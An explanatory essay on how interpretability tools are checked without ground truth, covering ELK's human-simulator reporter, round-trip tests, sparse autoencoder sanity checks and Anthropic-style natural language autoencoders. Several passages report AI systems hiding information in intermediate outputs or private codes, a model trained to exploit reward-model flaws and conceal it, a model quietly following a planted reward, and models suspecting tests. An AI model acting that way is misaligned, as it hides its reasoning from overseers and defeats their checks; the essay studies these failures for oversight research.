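A model's neutral answers can be false even if it has not learned a particular story. It may have learned to say what people would believe, in which case its answers are wrong whenever people are. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault.

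The system predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible series of actions, and people choose the outcomes that look good. But an action might let a thief take the diamond while making the camera keep showing it. To predict this image correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to train another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening.

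People can supply correct answers only for simple cases that they fully understand. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly on those. The direct translator puts the system's own information into words. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. They differ only when the video fools the person:

| Question after an undetectable theft | Direct translator | Human simulator |
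|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the vault? | No | Yes |
| Has a thief taken it? | Yes | No |
| Does the camera show what is really happening? | No | Yes |

Each set of answers is internally consistent. The human simulator can repeat its answers in any wording and under any pressure, so an evaluator who compares its statements will find a stable belief and no lies. An evaluator with ground truth could detect the error using MASK's separate measure of accuracy, but one who relies on the same video would mark the false answers as correct. If the people who supply the training answers make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

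False neutral answers can also make an honest statement look like a lie. Suppose the human simulator denied the theft under neutral conditions, but a pressuring prompt somehow led it to report what the system had represented. A test like MASK would record the true report as a lie because it contradicts the false denial.

Christiano and colleagues consider a stronger check, which compares the reporter's answers about different situations. In two almost identical situations, a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera, but the picture later tears in only one of them. A human simulator would report a theft only in the situation where the picture tears. An evaluator who saw both answers might realise that the reporter describes tampering only when people can see it.

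But training a reporter to pass this check could teach it to give answers that look consistent to people across all the situations they compare. Christiano and colleagues suspect there is always a way to do this without being honest, since otherwise consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth. Probes trained on negation consistency have the same problem, since they can track a person's opinion instead of the facts.

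Rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state does not solve the problem either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that a human simulator can use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that fit the video. Its answers then vary with the state but don't reveal what the system has represented.

Keeping a false story consistent across very many possible comparisons might take more computation than answering honestly, in which case training could favour the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues argue against this hope, but they call their argument far from watertight and leave open whether some consistency check would give honesty a large enough advantage.

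## Round trips through images, code and sparse autoencoders

A round trip tests a conversion by reversing it. An evaluator might have one model translate a letter from English into French and another translate it back, then compare the result with the original. The evaluator doesn't need to know French, because the correct answer is the original letter. But the evaluator still has no reference translation for checking the French text, which is usually what people want to use.

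A bad French translation can still lead to a perfect copy because round trips have two loopholes. First, the French text may contain hidden information. If the first model added the English original in tiny white type, the second could recover it however poor the French was. Second, many different intermediate texts can lead back to the same original. If the first model translates "Monday" as *mardi* (Tuesday) and the second translates *mardi* as "Monday", the letter comes back intact, but a French reader would get the wrong day. Training two models together to produce good copies rewards them for using either loophole.

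### A photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN, an image system from 2017, learns to turn one kind of picture into another, such as aerial photographs into street maps, without being shown which photograph matches which map. One network turns photographs into maps and another turns maps into photographs. Training pushes them to produce realistic pictures and to return a close copy of any picture that makes the round trip through both. This was meant to force each map to show what was in the photograph.

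Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler trained such a system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps (*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, 2017). When they gave it a new photograph, the copy it rebuilt from its own map was nearly identical to the original. The copy reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although that part of the map looked solid grey.

The researchers increased the contrast in the map and found a faint pattern in areas that had looked blank. They then added random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too little to see. This changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as stronger noise did, while noise that varied smoothly across the map did much less damage. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction. Most of the information about the photograph was evidently in fine detail that people cannot see.

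An ordinary map leaves out details such as the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, so no network could rebuild the exact photograph from it. Training still penalised every difference between the rebuilt photograph and the original, and hiding the details in the map reduced the penalty. The second network also adapted during training, so that smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make it produce a chosen photograph. Chu and colleagues suggest adding a separate channel to the map for the missing details, which would make hiding them less useful.

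An evaluator can look for hidden information without an answer key by altering the intermediate form while preserving its meaning, such as by compressing the map, and checking whether the original can still be reconstructed. This test doesn't detect errors that cancel out. If one network drew parks as lakes and the other turned lakes back into parks, the reconstruction would still match the original after compression.

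### Describing code and writing it again

Round trips are more trustworthy when something outside the models can check the result. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, used one to test how well language models handle real software, without paying programmers to write test questions:

1. Take a passage of code from a program that comes with unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as intended.
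2. Ask the model to describe the passage in at most 128 characters.
3. Delete the passage and have the same model write it again from the description and the surrounding code.
4. Run the unit tests.

The model writes three descriptions of each passage and one new version from each description. Its score is the share of new versions that pass.

To test whether this score tracks ability, the researchers compared it with the usual score on two benchmarks with human-written task descriptions, HumanEval (short Python functions) and ARCADE (data analysis tasks). Across seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, the correlation between the two scores was 0.96 on both benchmarks. The rank correlations were 0.90 and 0.81. The two scores also rose together across three models of the same size, so differences in size do not fully explain the correlation.

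Running the code helps because it compares what two pieces of code do instead of how they are written. In one example, the original code only looked at the oldest item in a list, but the model described this step as discarding the item. The new code written from that description removed the item and still passed, because the list would have dropped it anyway. Comparing the text would have counted this as a failure.

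Allamanis and colleagues had no tests to run for a second task, editing code, so they required an exact match with the original edit. Gemini Nano 2 achieved this 5.2% of the time and Gemini Pro 12.9%. A looser measure of overlapping text hardly distinguished the two models, at 72.3% and 73.7%. Most of the code stays the same in an edit, so even a model that changed nothing would do well on that measure.

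Unit tests also provide some ground truth, because programmers wrote them to specify what the code should do. But the tests cover only part of the code's behavior. When the researchers applied the method to real open-source projects, they had to discard about 40% of the passages because deleting them didn't change the test results.

The tests check only the final code, not the description, so a model could still exploit the first loophole by copying the code into the description and then copying it back. The researchers think this is unlikely in ordinary models, but warn that it could easily arise if developers trained a model on the round-trip score. The 128-character limit makes copying long passages harder.

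A model might also guess the missing code from its surroundings. The researchers measured this by replacing the description with "TODO: Implement." On HumanEval, this reduced the score of DeepSeek-Coder 33B, the best model, from 40.2% to 9.8%, so its descriptions were useful. PaLM 2-S, the weakest, did no worse without its descriptions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder converts a language model's activations into a list of features, then reconstructs the activations from that list. Researchers hope the features will correspond to concepts that people can understand. The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because each may respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model represents each concept as a direction in the space of possible activations, and it uses more directions than an activation has numbers.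 Each activation is then a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by a strength.

The autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. Its first half, the encoder, computes a strength for every feature. Its second half, the decoder, adds the features up to make a copy of the activation:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x̂ is the copy, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, zⱼ is its strength, and b is a constant. The autoencoder is sparse because nearly all the strengths are zero. For example, an autoencoder for activations of 2,304 numbers might have 73,728 features and use about 160 at a time.

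In the standard design, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|).

The first part is the squared distance between the activation x and its copy. The second penalises the use of features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly.

Researchers usually report the quality of the copies as the explained variance,

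1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̄ is the mean activation. It is 1 for perfect copies and 0 for an autoencoder that always returns the mean. Suppose there are two activations, (3, 1) and (1, 3). Their mean is (2, 2), at a squared distance of 2 from each. If the copies are (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), each has a squared error of 0.5, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75.

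The second loophole is a serious problem here because different sets of directions can have the same sum. Someone who walks a kilometre north-east ends up in the same place as someone who walks about 0.7 kilometres north and then the same distance east. Sparsity is supposed to exclude most of the wrong sets, on the theory that an autoencoder limited to a few features at a time needs the right ones to make a good copy. Researchers cannot test this theory directly on a real language model because nobody knows its true features.

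### A test with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the theory on artificial activations. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four autoencoder designs, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once. All features were equally common in a simple version of the test, while some were thousands of times more common than others in a more realistic version.

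| Design | How it chooses features | Recovered when equally common | Recovered in the realistic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps a fixed number of the strongest for each activation | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the strongest across a batch of activations | Almost none | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each feature | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Must also make copies using only the first part of its list | Almost none | 7–9% |

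In the realistic version, all four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71. An evaluator could not have told from this figure alone that one design had recovered about five times as many features as the others. In the simple version, the three unsuccessful designs reached about 0.67, although BatchTopK closely matched only three of the 3,200 features. With 3,200 directions to choose from, an autoencoder can presumably find 20 that add up to something close to most activations, even if the directions are wrong.

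The autoencoders recovered mainly the most common features. This makes sense, because learning a common feature improves more copies than learning a rare one. The researchers suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on every activation allows fewer alternative solutions.

A sparse autoencoder with higher explained variance can even learn worse features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger artificial test with 16,384 features, some of which can occur only together with a more general one, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The Matching Pursuit design reconstructed its inputs best but recovered features poorly. Matryoshka had the best feature recovery despite poor reconstruction. Reducing the number of dimensions made the features overlap more, which raised Matching Pursuit's explained variance and worsened its recovery of features.

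Korznikov and colleagues also tried their four designs on this benchmark, and Matryoshka came last. The two groups used different settings and somewhat different measures, so it is unclear which design is best at finding features.

### Partly random autoencoders

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three baselines whose training was restricted. The frozen-decoder baseline has random feature directions that never change. In the frozen-encoder baseline, the encoder responds to fixed random patterns in the activations, and training can change only its thresholds and the feature directions. In the soft-frozen-decoder baseline, each feature direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

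If the standard tests measure how well an autoencoder has found the model's features, these baselines should do much worse than a fully trained autoencoder. The table gives the results for BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Concept detection | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
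| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Concept detection, usually called sparse probing, measures how accurately a single feature can identify a property such as a text's language, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing test checks whether changing some features can make the model's output place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language.

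A fourth test measures how interpretable the features are. One language model describes what seems to activate a feature, and another uses the description to predict which texts will activate it. The baselines scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

A random autoencoder can do well at concept detection because, among its 73,728 features, a few will match almost any concept by chance. TopK's advantage also disappeared on real activations, where its partly random versions again came close to the fully trained one.

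Even so, training clearly improves an autoencoder. In 30 comparisons across models, layers and baselines, full training gave significantly higher explained variance in all 30, better concept detection in 21 and better editing in 20. The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature. But when the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, which leaves much less room for learning, the editing score fell only to 0.68. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

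In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models that had learned nothing because their parameters were random. The features were about as interpretable as those from trained models.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several interpretability researchers accepted this result but attributed part of it to the automatic method of describing features. The commenter was not surprised that autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model. Even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives, so a feature that responds to a particular word doesn't necessarily show that the model has learned anything about that word.

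### Do retrained autoencoders find the same features?

Researchers can also train two autoencoders on the same model and check whether they find the same features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features matched between training runs with different random starting values.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with one trained on 500 million. The copies from the 25- and 50-million-token autoencoders were generally almost as good as those from the 500-million-token one, but the features were still changing. The table gives the share of features that closely matched one in the 500-million-token autoencoder.

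| Training data | BatchTopK | Standard design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million tokens | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million tokens | 29% | 47% |

Two features counted as a close match only if they were paired in both the encoder and the decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Looser matches can be misleading. In one pair with a similarity of around 0.5, one feature responded to medical topics such as cancer and the other to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both features responded to comparatives such as those followed by "than".

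In two of the three example pairs the researchers published, the matching features had the same position in both lists. This suggests that the autoencoders started from the same random values, which would make their features more likely to match.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than the earlier figure of 30%, perhaps because they used a different model and compared only the decoder directions. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

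Removing the stable features also damaged the copies far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which often responded only to punctuation or fragments of words. The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered nearly the same part of the activation space each time. Similarly, two surveyors can make usable maps of the same field with grids set at different angles, though a line on one grid need not match any line on the other. So a researcher could trust such a group of features without trusting the label on any one of them.

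Gerasimov and colleagues also built new autoencoders from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new autoencoders reconstructed their inputs almost as well as ordinary ones, so choosing stable features need not reduce quality much.

Looking for the same feature in another training run is also a consistency check, and runs with the same data, design and training objective can share errors. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, for example, the objective favoured common features, so another run would probably miss many of the same rare ones.

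### Checking features against outside evidence

When the true features are known, researchers can also check how reliable the benchmarks are. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on the artificial activations from SynthSAEBench and compared their benchmark scores with how well they had recovered the true features. Concept detection was the most reliable benchmark, with rank correlations of up to 0.87. This supports the defenders' view that some standard tests are informative, although on simple concepts nearly all the autoencoders scored above 0.99, whatever the quality of their features.

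Another benchmark measures whether removing certain features can correct a biased classifier, such as one that has learned to associate doctors with men. Chanin included an ideal autoencoder built from the true features, and it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. On a real language model, scores on this benchmark sometimes fell as training went on.

Defenders can also point to steering, in which researchers fix a feature at a high strength while the model writes and check whether the corresponding concept appears in the text. Autoencoders had done worse than simple alternatives on AxBench, a steering benchmark, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that poor labels were partly to blame. Earlier researchers had mostly used language models to label features. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the topic tags that people had given their posts on Stack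 Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

With these labels, steering worked nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added parameters, but less well than telling the model to include the concept. The tags and the steered text provide evidence that doesn't depend on how well the autoencoder copies activations. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags in each set, after filtering for features likely to affect the output, so the results are weak evidence about a typical feature.

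## Explaining activations in words and rebuilding them

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation into a list of numbered features, and someone then has to work out what each feature means. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, published in May 2026, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English instead. One language model, the verbalizer, writes an explanation of the activation. A second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Nobody has a correct explanation to compare the verbalizer's with, so training rewards explanations that let the reconstructor closely match the original activation.

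A close copy is good evidence that an explanation contains information about the activation, but much weaker evidence that any particular sentence in it is true.

### How the two models learn

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model, whose activations the researchers want to explain. The researchers insert an activation into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word, and the verbalizer writes an explanation. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, reads the explanation and outputs a list of numbers as long as the activation.

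If h is the activation, z the explanation and R(z) the copy, training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖².

This is the same squared distance that sparse autoencoders minimise, but without a penalty for using too many features.

At first, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got only nonsense from the verbalizer, because the target model had never received an activation as input in place of a word. They therefore added a warm start, for which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote short summaries of what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each snippet. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This brought the explained variance to about 0.3 to 0.4.

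The main training then repeats four steps:

1. The verbalizer writes explanations for a batch of activations.
2. The reconstructor makes a copy from each explanation.
3. Reinforcement learning makes explanations that led to close copies more likely.
4. Ordinary training adjusts the reconstructor so that its copies come closer to the originals.

For Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the explained variance ended between 0.6 and 0.8.

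Because the objective doesn't reward readability, the explanations in some early runs without the warm start became garbled while the explained variance rose. The warm start prevents this by giving the verbalizer a readable style, and a penalty discourages it from moving far from that style. But the summaries used for the warm start are only Claude's guesses about another model's internal processing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these summaries introduce unknown biases.

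### Evidence that the explanations carry information

The content of an activation is generally unknown, but researchers can sometimes predict part of it. For example, if a conversation makes a user's occupation obvious, the model's activations probably represent it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests of this kind, and scores rose during training for all three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A model that read only the original text would also have done well, so these tests don't show that the explanations reveal anything new.

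A later test comes closer to showing this. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to guess the ages of bloggers, when books were written, and the native languages of people who wrote essays in English, wording each question 32 ways. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The explanations evidently brought out information that the model represented but could not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so explanations of a stronger model's activations would have less to add on these questions.

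Explanations can also describe activations that no text produced. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations to form analogies. The textbook example is "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which should give "queen". Across four models, the explanations mostly named the target word and rarely mentioned the subtracted one. A verbalizer that only listed the words in the analogy would have mentioned the subtracted word too.

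Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited explanations to see whether the target model's behaviour would change to match. In one case, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions of the explanation back into activations, then added the difference between the two to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

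In this experiment, the edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem because its edit didn't name the desired output. The user asked for an odd number, but a line of code in the prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and altered the activation to match, the model gave odd answers more often than it did after a random change to the activation. But the effect is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup on Anthropic's public interface.

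Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captures what the model believes about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, conclude from the edit only that the activation affects the choice of number, since a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards a certain output, could respond in the same way as a belief.

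### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

Safety tests are less informative if the model knows it is being tested, because it may behave differently in real use. Some models say in their written reasoning that they suspect a test, but a model could also suspect one without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read explanations at 50 random positions in each of Opus 4.6's responses, and counted the response as showing suspicion if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test.

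They could not check this measure against the model's real beliefs. But as in the chess tests, where nobody knew the value of a position, they did know how the answer should change when they changed the input:

- Suspicion should be more common in tests than in real use. It exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a suspicion. Anthropic gives figures of 26% for a well-known coding benchmark and less than 1% for real conversations.
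- Pushing the activations towards or away from a representation of being tested should raise or lower the measure. It did so in all six tests that the researchers tried.
- More realistic prompts should arouse less suspicion. Across 11 tests, the measure fell or stayed the same, although some differences were small enough to be noise.

These results suggest that the explanations track something related to suspicion, but Šekrst and Geld point out that that something may not be a belief about being tested. A model that only represented how artificial a prompt looked would show the same three patterns.

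The measure also doesn't show how strong a suspicion is, or how common suspicion is in absolute terms. If the researchers had read 500 positions per response instead of 50, they would presumably have counted more responses as showing suspicion. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the explanations showed less suspicion than the model's written reasoning, apparently because few of the 50 positions fell in the passage that expressed suspicion.

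### Finding a hidden motive

An auditing exercise provides stronger evidence because the researchers knew the correct answer. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models and to conceal this. The model had learned about the flaws, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, from made-up documents describing a University of Oxford paper. An AI auditor then had to find the cause of the model's many odd habits.

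Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% with other tools. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found explanations that mentioned known biases of reward models. It used these explanations to reach a conclusion that the researchers could confirm.

A rate of 12% to 15% is still low, and the advantage depended on the setup. The explanations helped the auditor find the motive behind the odd habits, but not significantly more of the habits themselves. They helped when the auditor could search all the training data, but not when it could search only the pretraining data, where the made-up documents were easy to find. Explanations from a verbalizer trained on a later layer of the model covered individual biases but not the general idea of exploiting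 reward models, so an auditor who chose that layer might have missed the motive.

### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

One of the texts that Bazzani and Mossing used announces an event run by a university's Korean language programme, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The explanation was right about the event's connection to Korean, its setting at an American university and, in the last paragraph, the text breaking off after "awareness of". But its first sentence attributed the event to a student organisation at Berkeley that was promoting a Korean language club at Loyola Chicago.

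Such mistakes are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations of Opus 4.6's activations into claims and compare each claim with the original text. Claims about the text's theme were accurate about 64% of the time, while claims about specific details, such as people or titles, were accurate about a quarter of the time. Most false claims were still related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbalizer named a real historical source that the passage didn't mention.

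The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the rebuilt activations became more accurate. This is surprising because deleting a true claim from an explanation reduced accuracy more, on average, than deleting a false one, so training should have favoured true claims. For a single claim, however, the effect of deletion was too noisy to show whether the claim was true, so the reconstructor provides only a weak check on whether claims are true. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring positions were also more likely to be true, but this is another agreement check, and the same verbalizer can repeat its mistakes.

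Explanations can become less useful as the copies improve. Bazzani and Mossing tracked scores on several known-answer tests over 500 rounds of training. All the scores improved greatly in the first 100 rounds. After that, the explanations became less informative about a book's period and about how Qwen had solved a mathematics problem, although the copies kept getting closer to the originals. This is a mild case of overoptimisation. The researchers suggest that the verbalizer replaced information useful to an auditor with information more useful for the reconstruction.

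The researchers also tried to reduce false claims by having another model, the judge, compare the explanations with the text and reward accuracy. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague. It described the Korean event only as an academic event or presentation, probably at a university. When they used the reward only for the last 50 rounds, the claims became substantially more accurate without losing much detail. But the judge assessed only claims about the text and its likely continuation, because it couldn't check claims about the model's inner state.

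### Starting from false descriptions

If true explanations gave lower reconstruction error, training should correct a verbalizer that starts out producing false ones. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment that tested this. The experimenters repeated Anthropic's method on Qwen2.5-7B but asked Claude to write false descriptions for the warm start. For example, for a notice about a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

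The table compares the result with an ordinary warm start. A claim counts as plausible if it is true of the original text.

| | Ordinary descriptions | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Explained variance at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Training nearly closed the gap in explained variance but did little to make the false explanations truer. It also made the ordinary explanations less plausible. Someone who saw only the final explained variance could not have known that one verbalizer made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other.

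Training does remove text that is useless for reconstruction. In another version, the experimenters ended every description with the Roman senator Cato's demand that Carthage be destroyed. The sentence disappeared within 100 rounds, presumably because it took up space and was the same for every activation. A false statement that varies with the text can survive because the reconstructor can learn which activations it accompanies.

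The false explanations also had some true content. Even when told to make everything false, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and these words are very informative about the activation. A verbalizer trained only on the final paragraph of the descriptions, which concerns the last word, reached an explained variance of 0.67. Bazzani and Mossing similarly found that a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B reached 0.64 from the last 12 tokens of the text with no explanation. An explanation can therefore score well by quoting a few words, whatever else it contains.

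The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual training documents. The 7.6% is far below the accuracy for Opus 4.6, so larger models may well write truer explanations. But the false start shows that a high explained variance doesn't guarantee true explanations.

### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether the copy depends on the specific claims in an explanation, using the verbalizer and reconstructor that Anthropic's researchers had released for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model replaced each of 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with a false alternative and left the rest of the explanation unchanged. The reconstructor then made a new copy from the edited explanation. If the new copy was noticeably worse, Dingeto counted the claim as grounded.

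A copy scored 0 if it was no closer to its own activation than to an unrelated one, and 1 if it was perfect. Copies rebuilt from the original explanations averaged 0.84. A claim counted as grounded if the score dropped by more than 0.05, and only 2.1% of the claims met that threshold. Thresholds of 0.02 and 0.10 gave 4.2% and 1.6%.

These figures are lower bounds, because the reconstructor can miss information that the activations contain. In a control test, a similar method detected only 28% of the topics that the activations were known to encode. If the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, which is only a guess, the true share would still be below 10%. The figures also depend on how precise the edits are. When a different model made the edits, it often changed nearby text too, which made the grounded share look about seven times as large.

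The copy depends mostly on the general meaning of the explanation. Paraphrasing the whole explanation preserved 89% of the score, while hiding its nouns and other content words left only 4%. Dingeto also trained probes on the activations, and their accuracy on specific facts was about a third of their accuracy on the general topic. Many of the details may therefore be missing from the activation, in which case the verbalizer has nothing to base them on and no reconstructor could check them.

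An ungrounded claim can still be true. If an explanation correctly says the text is about Berkeley, the verbalizer may have inferred this from the general topic. But a good reconstruction score gives almost no reason to believe that detail.

### Private codes

In other cases a false claim does affect the copy, because the two models have come to use its words as a code. Dingeto studied this with small language models trained on made-up stories. Each story followed a template that gave a name, a place and an object, and later an activity and an ending. Dingeto read the activation between the object and the activity, so it could not contain the activity or the ending.

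In one example, the explanation led to a copy that scored 0.94, although it got nearly everything wrong:

| Detail | Story | Explanation | Fall in score when the word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The copy depended on three of the false words and hardly at all on the one true word. The most important word, "paint", describes something that had not yet happened in the story, so the reconstructor must have learned to associate it with something else. Like the hypothetical map that shows parks as lakes, the explanation can mislead a reader and still be used to rebuild the original.

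Codes like this appeared in all five of Dingeto's runs with the standard method. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto trained another reconstructor that had never seen the original pair's explanations. The copy depended on between 53% and 89% of the coded words with the original reconstructor, but on only 8% to 23% with the new one. True words still mattered, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse.

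Denamganaï proves that no score based on reconstruction alone can rule out such codes. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor, and σ any rule that replaces each text with a different one and can be reversed. For example, σ might swap the words "forest" and "market". If the verbalizer's output passes through σ, and the reconstructor reverses σ before reading, the copy of an activation h is

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h)),

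which is the same as before. The score cannot change, but a person who reads the explanation now gets the wrong place. The proof applies to models of any size, though it doesn't show that training will produce such a code.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their explanations for hidden messages by paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The explained variance fell only slightly, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. But these tests would probably not expose a code that uses "market" to mean "forest", because a French translation would still refer to a market. An independent reconstructor is a better test for that kind of code.

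### Choosing between a true and a false account

An explanation should, above all, help a reader tell what is true from what is false. Denamganaï tested this on the released verbalizers for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. A language model wrote a short, true account of part of a conversation, then created up to eight false versions by changing one or two claims, such as "trademark" to "copyright". Another language model read the verbalizer's explanation of an activation from the end of the conversation and had to pick the true account.

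Some false versions are easy to spot without any evidence, so Denamganaï repeated the test with an explanation from a different conversation and measured how much the right explanation improved on this baseline. The gain is 0% if the explanation didn't help and 100% if it led to perfect choices.

The gain was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. When the same judge read the conversation instead of the explanation, the gain was 92% to 100%. The explanations were much more useful for recognising which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. They evidently identify the subject but lose most of the details that distinguish a true account from a similar false one.

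A private code between each verbalizer and its reconstructor could have caused this failure, so Denamganaï had each reconstructor read the other verbalizer's explanations. Gemma's reconstructor did as well with Qwen's explanations as Qwen's own reconstructor did. With Gemma's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor did better than Qwen's when the true account kept its original wording, so Gemma's verbalizer and reconstructor had apparently developed some private conventions. But both sets of explanations were poor guides to the truth, so private codes don't explain the failure.

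This test is stricter than the way Anthropic applies the method. It uses one activation per conversation and covers details, whereas Anthropic's researchers read explanations at many positions and look for themes. Anyone could also answer all of the test's questions by reading the conversation, without an explanation.

Denamganaï therefore also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which can't be determined from the conversation alone. Running the model again without the hint provided the ground truth. A simple probe could find this information in the activations of both models, but the verbalizer's explanations never mentioned the hint and did little to help a judge answer the question. Bazzani and Mossing saw no improvement on a similar question after the first 100 rounds of training. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what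 the model would have done without the hint. The probe's success fits poorly with this suggestion, but Bazzani and Mossing studied a different model.

### Explanations as hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise researchers to look for recurring themes rather than take individual claims literally, and to treat those themes as hypotheses to check by other means. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which suggested that the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training examples and found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

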